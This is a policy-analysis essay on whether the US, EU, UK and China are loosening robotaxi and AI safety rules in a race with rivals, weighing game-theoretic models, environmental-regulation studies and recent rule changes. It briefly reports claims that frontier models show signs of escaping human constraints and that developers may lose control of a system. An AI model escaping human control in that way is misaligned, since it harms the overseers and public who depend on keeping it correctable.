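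These results would support the third link but not the first, since people responded to their rival while their own risk tolerance made no detectable difference. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so the finding needs to be replicated. The players were also individuals risking their own money, whereas a government that copies a rival exposes its citizens to the risk and has to answer to ministries, courts and companies, which the experiment left out.

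### Crashes at home and disasters abroad

Robotaxi crashes harm people only in the country where they happen, so if China tolerated more crashes in order to grow its industry, Germany could keep its own standards and lose only business.

When harm crosses borders, a country's own caution protects it less. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 20, and loose rules in one country create a 30 percent chance of one, for an expected loss of 6. If the harm stays at home, country B avoids the whole 6 by keeping strict rules. If one disaster anywhere would ruin everybody, B already faces the 30 percent chance created by country A's loose rules. Loosening its own rules would raise the chance of at least one disaster to 51 percent, which adds an expected loss of only 4.2. B therefore gains less from caution and is more tempted to follow A, even though the world has more to lose.

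Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster harms mainly the country that deployed the technology. Their main results held because states still took risks to win, but states lost one reason to rush. When the harm is shared, a state may rush to finish first partly to stop a reckless rival from causing a disaster, but it has no such reason if the rival would harm only itself.

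Shared harm also gives countries more reason to agree on limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states see that catastrophe as a small loss, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they see it as a very large loss, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each may want to pause only if the other does, as in the last row of the table above. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

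Public attitudes could matter here, because the choice depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is strengthening and cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Most of their evidence also concerns experts and the public rather than the officials who would have to agree to a pause. Still, if the researchers are right, a frightened public on both sides would make a race less likely.

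Countries can also leave safety to one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome relative to the winner's. Precautions then work like a public good, because everyone benefits from them but each country would prefer that others take them.

### Forces that push the other way

Strict rules can spread abroad too. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's tough limits on car emissions. Manufacturers had to build cleaner cars to sell there, and then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

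In the two-country game, A's loose rules would then barely help its exporters, who have to meet B's standard anyway. The payoffs would be closer to 6 and 4 than to 10 and −3, and A would choose strict rules without any pressure from B. This happens only if the strict market is too large to abandon and the product is hard to split into versions.

Robotaxis only partly meet the second condition. A company that fits backup brakes to satisfy European regulators may well fit them to every car, but it can easily program the same car to drive more cautiously in Munich than in Wuhan. A rule about how developers train AI models could affect users everywhere, since training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. A rule about what a model may do for users is easier to confine to one region, and a developer can also delay its European launch or skip it.

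Accidents can also remove a fast mover's advantage. Cruise lost its Californian permits after one crash and never resumed its driverless service. If A's government expects episodes like that, its accident cost is higher than it first appears, and if that cost is above 5, the government no longer wants to loosen first. An accident can also hurt companies that weren't involved. The freeze after Baidu's outage in Wuhan held up Pony AI and WeRide, and a bad enough crash in A could turn B's public against B's own cautious fleet.

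Late movers can learn from the experience of early movers. In *The Race to the Middle* (2015), Magnuson argues that American states often drift toward established, mediocre rules instead of racing to either extreme. A state that adopts a familiar regime already knows roughly how it works. Companies prefer rules they recognise, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

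Most of this could apply between countries, except the last point, because no world government can overrule a country with unusual rules. A late mover can copy the permit conditions that worked abroad and buy a more mature system, so it loses less by trailing. In the game, B stays strict once it loses nothing by trailing. Learning from others helps much less in a race where the first to finish wins outright.

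### What happened to environmental rules

People have predicted for decades that governments will compete for factories by tolerating more pollution, creating a race to the bottom in environmental regulation. Researchers have therefore had time to test this prediction.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. It argues that a regulatory race requires companies to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. It finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Domestic politics more often produces a patchwork of different rules, and where rules do become alike, the cause is usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

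Uber's 2016 move to Arizona, whose governor had courted the company, looks like a rare case of a company moving to a place with looser rules. But a robotaxi company that moves its testing to a permissive state must still satisfy the strict state if it wants passengers there. It can't serve San Francisco riders from Phoenix, so a strict government with a rich market has more bargaining power than one trying to keep a factory.

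European evidence points firmly against a race to the bottom. CORDIS's *Globalisation good for the environment finds EU study* describes a project that followed 40 environmental policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that they became stricter and more alike. In a related study of 24 countries up to 2005, Holzinger and Sommerer found a clear race to the top. International harmonisation had a clear effect on how strict the rules were, and economic competition had none.

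Harmonisation within the EU may have prevented a race to lower environmental standards. Holzinger and Knill (*Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, 2004) argue that cooperation within the EU overlapped with competition between its members and changed how they adjusted their policies. If harmonisation did prevent a race, the European record is a poor guide to the United States and China, which have no common legislature to set a minimum standard for AI.

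American evidence is less reassuring. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found that states adjusted how strictly they enforced surface-mining rules in response to regional competitors. Konisky (2007) described the findings of such studies as mixed. The evidence that states responded to one another was robust, but there was less agreement on whether their responses formed a race to the bottom, since a state that copies its neighbours could be copying stricter ones.

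The newest study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, supports the race-to-the-bottom theory. It examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. The theory predicts that states will relax enforcement when their competitors are laxer but won't tighten it as much when their competitors are stricter. The study found that pattern for both kinds of rule, and for mining it was stronger under Republican presidents.

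The European and American results are easier to reconcile because the studies measured different things. The European studies mostly tracked the policies governments adopted, while the American ones tracked how strictly states enforced federal rules. A government under competitive pressure might keep a strict law but inspect less often, which attracts less attention than repealing the law. Competition between countries could weaken robotaxi safety in the same way, if regulators kept their permit rules but asked fewer questions about each crash.

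Officials seem to feel this pressure. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, a survey-based study, found that American state regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. But regulators can worry about local jobs without thinking about a rival state.

A Chinese case suggests that a central government can curb competition between local governments by changing what it rewards. *Bureaucratic Incentives and Environmental Competition* analysed more than 250,000 sales of industrial land in 279 cities, where local officials had competed for investment by selling land cheaply. The officials became less inclined to do so once their superiors also began judging them on environmental protection. They competed on land prices rather than safety rules, but the same kind of official decides on robotaxi permits. National governments have no superior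 that could reward them for caution in this way.

A cautious country can also compete without lowering its standards. In a theoretical model, Canta, Cremer and Gahvari (2026) consider trade between one country that cares about pollution and another that doesn't. They find that the unconcerned country need not become the exporter of the polluting product, as is usually expected, because the concerned country can subsidise its own, cleaner firms and win business back. A government worried about trailing in robotaxis could similarly pay for test tracks or the first few hundred cars while keeping its safety requirements. This costs money and works best for countries that are already close to competitive.

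### Whether weaker AI rules buy a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) disputes the premise of the argument for a race. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should delay or weaken AI rules until it has secured its lead, because each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight would. The belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, if rules slow developers down, and if being first adds more security than the unregulated technology takes away.

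Abiri's main evidence for the first point is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spread through published models, stolen data and researchers who changed jobs.

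Converging test scores may exaggerate how far China had caught up, because two models can both do well on an easy test but perform differently on harder work. David Sacks still put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. His estimate supports Abiri's view that leads are short, but also suggests that a short lead can last a while if the leader keeps improving.

Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is more uneven. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. Firms that completed its tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better firms to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but that survey was about digital assets, usually meaning cryptocurrencies.

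Two of Abiri's other examples could support the opposing side. Abiri counters the idea that Chinese developers work without rules by noting that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri also argues that regulators can be quick, since the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. If Chinese developers faced nothing similar, a ten-month review of each model could use up the whole lead that Sacks estimated.

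A short lead supports both sides of the argument, because weakening the rules gains a country little that its rival won't soon have, but a modest delay could put the rival in front. Which matters more depends on how much difference a few months make. For ordinary products, being six months late is a commercial nuisance. But six months might decide the race if one country could use a much more capable system to keep all others behind it, and test scores from 2024 can't rule out that possibility. Abiri argues that deregulation would make a country less safe even while it led, by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, biological weapons more accessible later, and advanced AI harder to control eventually.

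## Whether countries have loosened their rules to keep up

American and European officials have often mentioned foreign rivals while changing their rules for driverless cars and AI. That alone doesn't show a race to the bottom, because officials who want a change for other reasons may cite China to help win the argument.

### What would count as a race

A rule change is good evidence of a race to the bottom if it meets three conditions:

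1. The rule became weaker, so that a less safe machine can reach the public or regulators learn less about its failures.
2. Officials acted because of a rival.
3. Neither better safety evidence nor administrative delay explains the change.

Dropping a requirement that protects nobody, such as a rear-view mirror in a taxi with no driver, doesn't weaken a rule in this sense. Motive is harder to establish, but competition with a rival country is a less likely motive if officials had planned the change before the rival pulled ahead, or if a domestic company lobbied for it. The last condition excludes governments that relaxed a rule after millions of safe miles, or postponed one because the technical work was late.

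The test is strict, since officials usually have several motives. It also misses cases where a government feared falling behind and so never wrote a rule.

Each change below counts as loosening, delay, harmonisation or tightening. Loosening lowers a requirement or admits machines earlier with fewer checks. Delay postpones a requirement without changing it. Harmonisation gives several countries a common rule, and tightening adds or raises a requirement.

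### American cars without pedals

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. NHTSA is rewriting the standards for cars that no human will ever drive. It has proposed freeing such cars from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and brake pedals, among other things.

Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said in July 2026 that it would "absolutely" consider ending requirements for steering wheels. A week later, Morrison explained that federal standards don't require steering wheels and only contain "some indirect references" to them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The standards also don't stop a company from running driverless cars that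 have steering wheels, as Waymo does.

Under the brake proposal of 26 June 2026, a car without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal but would have to stop within the same distance as before, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Testers would start measuring when the software sends the braking command, instead of when a foot presses the pedal. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope. The braking system would also have to be on board, so a company couldn't rely on an outside signal to stop the car.

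The brakes themselves would therefore be no worse. However, the test starts after the software has decided to brake, and that decision is where driverless cars tend to fail. In Tempe, for example, the software in Uber's car didn't recognise a pedestrian in time to brake properly. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* acknowledges the gap and says that the agency is separately developing requirements for real driving situations. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the agency had not yet proposed any when it published the brake rule.

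The bigger change is to how many cars a company can sell without the required controls. It currently needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework*. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the agency first granted one for commercial robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2026. Exemptions let regulators review a design before it goes on sale. NHTSA says companies may not need them once the new standards are complete, so companies could certify these cars themselves and build as many as they liked. Regulators would then have less control over how fast an unproven design spreads.

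Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy cited competition with China when he launched the policy in April 2025, saying "we're in a race with China to out-innovate", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025). That September he warned that if America didn't lead, "our adversaries will fill the void". By September 2026, in the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, his stated reasons were fewer road deaths and better mobility, under the heading of American leadership. The legal notices are more technical. NHTSA justified dropping the gear display by saying the change "will not impact vehicle safety", since the display exists to help a human drive.

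Duffy's remarks are decent evidence that rivalry mattered, but other explanations for the changes are at least as good. NHTSA had already adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels in 2022, under President Biden. The changes would also help Tesla, whose Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has lobbied for a federal framework. Brake pedals also serve no purpose in a car without a driver, which is a reason to change the rules regardless of competition with China.

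### Less information about crashes

A less publicised American change comes closer to passing the test. The April 2025 policy still requires companies to report crashes but lets them disclose less about each one. According to Spitler, they no longer have to provide information on whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, which self-driving software it was using, or even basic details of what happened. Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said the policy let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

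This rule became weaker, and Duffy announced the change in the same statement in which he mentioned the race with China. NHTSA says it removed duplicate and unnecessary requirements. That could explain the shorter forms, but it is a poor explanation for hiding crash descriptions from outsiders who want to know why these cars fail. Still, companies dislike paperwork and disclosure with or without a foreign rival, and this administration has also cut regulation in fields where China is hardly a competitor. Rivalry was probably a contributing cause of the loosening, not the only one. The change also fits the American studies of environmental rules, which found that competition affected enforcement while the laws stayed in place.

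On the day it proposed the brake rule, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme the Biden administration had proposed shortly before leaving office. Companies would have reported more to regulators and the public in exchange for possible exemptions. NHTSA said it withdrew the programme because it expected few companies to join. The carmakers' lobby had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Because AV STEP never took effect, withdrawing it didn't weaken any existing rule, but the government gave up a chance to learn more about the cars.

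### Tighter rules later, and a ban on the rival

NHTSA also wants to tighten its rules. Morrison aims to finish standards for how automated cars behave on the road before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The standards would define skills the cars must have and tests to measure those skills. Claims Journal reports that the effort follows a series of mishaps, including Waymo's problems in construction zones and with school buses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a standards body to develop the standards.

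If all goes to plan, the federal government will remove equipment requirements before it adds driving requirements, so unlimited numbers of cars without manual controls could be on the road before any federal test of how they drive. The lack of controls could also make some failures worse. Morrison has complained that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move stalled robotaxis, and nobody can drive one away if it has no steering wheel. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) covers a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

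Congress is also considering whether states should keep their power over automated vehicles. Thirty-one states have their own policies, according to SCSP, a think tank focused on technology and national security, which sees this patchwork as an American weakness against China. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough, and would stop states from banning the sale of a vehicle that has one. Smart Cities Dive reports that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and that Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, saying that "we have to make sure safety is [of] the utmost importance".

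Dingell is as worried about China as her colleagues. In December 2026 she helped broker a deal on a bill to keep Chinese vehicles out of the country, which the Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the ban would last at least 15 years and that the House was due to vote on it the following week. An existing policy already shuts Chinese carmakers out in practice. The bill's supporters talk about surveillance and subsidised competition, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of its sponsors, called a Chinese car "a driving spy machine on wheels" (Cappelletti and Tang, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*, 2026).

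A ban like this makes countries less likely to compete by loosening safety rules. If Baidu can't sell rides in Phoenix, Waymo can't lose customers to it there, so the United States loses less by keeping strict rules. American companies would still compete with Chinese ones in the Gulf and Europe, but they have to meet local rules there. The remaining pressure to loosen rules at home comes mainly from the advantage of scale, since a company that grows quickly in America has more money and data to use abroad.

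### Europe's testing declaration

In June 2026 transport ministers from 17 European countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, signed a declaration on testing automated vehicles across borders. China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up a common testing framework, seven years behind schedule. The ministers agreed on how to coordinate tests but, despite the headline, didn't license any robotaxi service.

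In October 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a technology conference in Turin that self-driving cars were "already a reality in the United States and China". She said the same should be true in Europe and proposed a network of pilot cities. Her remarks suggest that foreign progress made Europe keener to test the cars. But a plan that is seven years late was conceived before that progress was so visible, and harmonising how countries test the cars doesn't in itself lower anyone's standard.

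The declaration could still lead to looser rules. Hervé de Treglode, a specialist in autonomous vehicles quoted by China Daily, attributed Europe's slow progress to its good public transport and to rules such as the requirement for a safety driver. He said companies in the United States and China start in one neighbourhood, remove the safety driver and then launch commercially. If European governments dropped the requirement because other countries had, without first seeing how the cars perform locally, that would be much better evidence of a race than the declaration.

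Europe has also tightened a rule for ordinary cars. In July 2026 the EU began requiring a camera that monitors the driver's face. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) contrasts this requirement with the American plans announced the same week. The contrast is a little unfair, because the American plans are for driverless cars. EU lawmakers had also agreed on the underlying legislation in 2019, so the requirement is weak evidence of how Europe responds to robotaxis today.

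### Britain's early pilots

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also makes companies, rather than the person in the car, liable for harm a vehicle causes while driving itself. The government doesn't expect the whole Act to be in effect until 2027. In June 2025 it announced that companies could start small driverless taxi and bus pilots in spring 2026, before the full authorisation system exists.

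The transport secretary at the time, Heidi Alexander, said the cars could bring jobs and investment and put Britain "among the world-leaders in new technology". She added that road safety was at the heart of the pilots. She gave mainly economic reasons and named no particular rival, though wanting to be among the world leaders implies a comparison with other countries.

The pilots loosen the rules mildly, since passengers could ride before the permanent safety checks are in place, but the eventual standard hasn't changed. Spitler notes that companies in London also need to work with the city and complete tests before carrying passengers. By autumn 2026, robotaxis in Britain were still in road tests. Administrative delay explains part of the decision. The previous government had hoped to have self-driving cars on the road by 2026, and the pilots stayed close to that date after the rest of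 the law was delayed. Britain therefore meets the first condition weakly and arguably fails the other two.

### What China's standard requires

China, the country that others say they are racing, has tightened its rules. In August 2026 it announced its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, to take effect on 1 July 2027. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standards body approved the standard, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026).

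The central requirement is that an automated system must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver doing the same driving, and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

An invented example shows how much higher it could be. Suppose such drivers cover 10 percent of the distance driven in a city but cause 50 of its 100 injuries a year. Everyone else causes the other 50 over 90 percent of the distance, so their injury rate is 50/90, or about 56 percent, of the average. A machine that matched them would be 1.8 times as safe as the average driver, so in the acceptance rule *m* ≤ *h*/*k*, the standard would set *k* at 1.8. That is below the multiples Liu and colleagues calculated for Chinese respondents, which averaged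 2.4 for injuries and 4.7 for deaths. By this estimate, the government requires less safety than its citizens said they wanted, but more than parity with the average driver.

Regulators have to check this with simulations and test drives, because a new model has been driven too little before approval for them to judge it by counting deaths. China also issued standards for simulation testing in 2026. In practice, the rule's strictness will depend on which situations the tests cover and how well the hypothetical attentive driver is assumed to drive.

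For Level 3 cars, the standard covers the handover between machine and driver. The car must show whether automated driving is ready, on or off. While it drives, it must monitor whether the driver can take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a planned sequence that brings it to the safest state it can reach. The details of this manoeuvre matter because a car that simply stops in a busy lane, as Baidu's did in Wuhan, may create a new danger.

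Most automated driving in China falls outside these requirements. In the first half of 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars sold there had Level 2 systems, the kind in use before the fatal Xiaomi crash. Regulators have introduced a separate standard for these systems.

China Daily, a state newspaper, describes the standard as tightening safety requirements, which seems right. The standard is also meant to help the industry. Rao Qing, an executive at the self-driving company Momenta, welcomed a phase in which "large-scale commercialization is built on safety and clear regulatory benchmarks". Clear rules let a company design one car for the whole country, and large incumbents may like rules that small competitors struggle to meet. But this is a different kind of competition from lowering safety to get ahead.

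The standard's "qualified and attentive" driver is also nearly the same as Britain's "careful and competent" one, and UN rules on automated lane-keeping use similar language. The United States may find this approach hard to copy because federal law requires its standards to be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a car complies, but nobody can be certain what an attentive driver would have done in every situation.

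### Chinese robotaxis on foreign streets

Chinese companies are taking part in services or trials in Zagreb, Madrid, Munich, London and Luxembourg. Their arrival could put pressure on host countries to loosen their rules. The companies might threaten to go elsewhere, local carmakers might ask for looser rules so they can catch up, and voters who have seen the cars abroad might ask why they can't have them at home.

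Countries show some sign of competing to host self-driving tests. Peng Jun, the head of Pony AI, praised Luxembourg's "forward-looking regulatory environment" before a trial there. A small country with no large carmaker has reason to attract companies through its rules, as Arizona did with Uber. But Luxembourg can't offer access to passengers in Paris, so France has little need to match its terms. A common European testing framework would further weaken companies' threats to leave, because they would face similar conditions in the next country.

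Many of the Chinese companies also have local partners who want the cars approved. Pony AI is working in Luxembourg with the carmaker Stellantis and the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt. Bolt's chief executive, Markus Villig, told a trade website that Europe would inevitably follow other regions. WeRide has developed a driverless minibus with Renault. If Europe loosens its rules, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese pressure or European lobbying was the cause, because the same partnerships would benefit either way.

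So far the Chinese companies appear to be adapting to European rules. Zagreb's service uses a safety driver except on trips for invited passengers, and the cars in London and Munich are in trials. The new Chinese standard could make strict European rules easier to keep, because companies that already have to match an attentive driver at home would find a similar requirement easier to meet abroad. But the standard applies to cars sold in China, and a company could run different software in Europe.

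Trade talks may be a more direct threat to European rules. European authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Fischer, the US strategy of September 2026 seeks foreign recognition of self-certification. The EU and the United States had already said in a joint statement in August 2025 that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. If Europe accepted self-certified driverless cars in exchange for lower tariffs, American bargaining power would have weakened European safety checks, rather than a lead that came from a risk-tolerant public.

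### Europe postpones its AI rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

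| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason was that companies couldn't prepare properly, because the technical standards on how to comply with the law were late and several member states hadn't appointed the authorities to enforce it. The change also came amid worries about competition. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that European companies were "held back by layers of rigid rules". Earlier that year, the heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The year before, a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling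 behind the United States and China in technology.

The Omnibus is a delay, and it fails the third condition because the standards really were late. But the late standards don't fully explain it. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixed the dates instead, so if the standards arrive early, companies will get extra time that administrative delay doesn't justify.

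The amendment did not postpone the AI Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which also suggests that the EU is not racing. These duties are the part of the Act closest to the contest with America and China, so a government afraid of losing that contest would presumably have postponed them first. However, they fall mainly on American developers, because Europe has few of its own. The amendment also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, which began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). None of this changes the safety approval of self-driving cars, which the EU handles under separate vehicle laws.

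### Washington against the states

The clearest American loosening of AI rules came on President Trump's first day back in office, when he revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he issued a replacement order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The government lost information about dangerous models, although there was no new evidence that they had become safer. But a rival country probably did not cause the change. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024 and gave a partisan reason for it, and DeepSeek's R1 model, the best-known Chinese breakthrough, came out only on the day of the revocation.

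Rivalry features more clearly in the campaign against state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that excessive state regulation stood in the way. This meets the second condition as well as any case does. It doesn't yet meet the first, because a president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

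The states have meanwhile passed stricter laws.

| State | In force | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

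These details come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). According to GCSP, the incidents California wants reported include the theft of a model's weights and a developer losing control of a system.

The governors gave reasons close to those of Andrew Charlton, the Australian minister who argues that rules win trust. Gavin Newsom of California said SB 53 "builds public trust". New York's Kathy Hochul said the RAISE Act built on California's law to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after legislators accepted changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the bill closer to California's law, much as Magnuson's "race to the middle" would predict. New York's rules were still stricter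 than before.

The federal government has also begun to ask for some testing. GCSP reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. This is slightly stricter than policy in 2025 but weaker than the compulsory reporting that Trump had revoked. It might also be a case the test misses, in which fear of a rival prevents a strict rule from being written. David Sacks was making that argument in public the same month, but it is unknown whether he persuaded the people who drafted the order.

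Members of Congress have since put forward three larger proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance, but it would still tighten the rules because the government could block a model.

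### China promises faster legislation

China has no single AI law. It regulates AI through technical standards and separate measures, such as security assessments for public chatbots. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, ifeng, November 2026). The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

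So far China has only promised to tighten its rules, and its laws can take years to pass. Faster legislation also won't necessarily be strict, since a law could be written to promote the industry. But the stated concern is safety, and nothing suggests that Beijing is relaxing its rules because America has better models. If China were behaving like the trailing country in a race, one would expect it to be relaxing them.

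Regulatory approaches have even converged somewhat. GCSP notes that China's standards body, South Korea's AI law and a draft bill in the US Congress all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. GCSP has reason to stress the similarities, because its commentary promotes a report calling for a global agreement. A shared threshold also doesn't show what rules apply above it, and the American bill was only a draft. Still, governments in a race to the bottom would have no obvious reason to choose the same threshold.

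### How the cases compare

| Change | Class | Did the rule become weaker? | Did officials cite rivalry? | Is there another explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US equipment rules for driverless cars | Loosening (proposed) | Brakes no, control over numbers yes | Yes | Pedals are useless without a driver; Tesla gains |
| US crash reporting | Loosening | Yes | Yes | Only partly: duplicate paperwork |
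| 17-country testing declaration | Harmonisation | No | Yes, in a related speech | Years behind schedule |
| UK early pilots | Loosening | Slightly | Only in general terms | Main law delayed |
| China's Level 3 and 4 standard | Tightening | No | No | – |
| EU Digital Omnibus, high-risk duties | Delay | For 12 to 16 months | In general terms | Technical standards late |
| Revocation of Biden's AI order | Loosening | Yes | Yes | Campaign promise |
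| Federal order against state AI laws | Attempted loosening | Not yet | Yes | Wider hostility to regulation |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Tightening | No | No | – |
| China's AI legislation | Tightening (promised) | No | No | – |

No case clearly meets all three conditions. The crash-reporting change comes closest, followed by the attack on state AI laws, which would meet them more easily if it succeeded. Both come from a US administration that favors deregulation anyway, so it is hard to know how much they would have differed without competition from China.

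### Do the changes follow public opinion?

The table below compares the countries' recent direction with public attitudes. Its first two columns repeat Ipsos's net score on feeling safe in a self-driving car and the preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. German opinion stands in for the EU's.

| Country | Safe in a self-driving car | Safety over innovation (points) | Self-driving rules | AI laws |
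|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | +39 | 1.3 (not significant) | Tightening | Tightening promised |
| Germany | −21 | 21.0 | Harmonisation | Delay |
| United States | −25 | 16.8 | Loosening proposed, tightening planned | Federal loosening, state tightening |
| United Kingdom | −28 | 22.2 | Mild loosening | – |

On the whole, China is tightening its rules and the other countries in the table are loosening theirs. We would expect the reverse if public attitudes shaped rules as argued. But four countries are weak evidence, and the table shows which way rules are moving, not how strict they are. China had no mandatory national standard for these cars to begin with, so almost any rule would count as tightening.

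The last part of the argument predicts that cautious countries will loosen their rules when a more tolerant one pulls ahead. It has more apparent support than the earlier parts, because the United States and Britain, both with nervous publics, have loosened some rules. But in a race to the bottom the tolerant country loosens its rules first, and China isn't lowering its safety rules for others to match. The United States also isn't behind in robotaxis. Waymo has the largest single fleet whose size is known, and Duffy described the country as racing to keep its place.

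American officials seem to be responding to how fast Chinese companies are growing and paying little attention to what Chinese regulators require of them. SCSP similarly views American public opinion in terms of deployment. It reports that only about 30 to 35 percent of Americans would ride in a fully autonomous vehicle, and lists this as a barrier.

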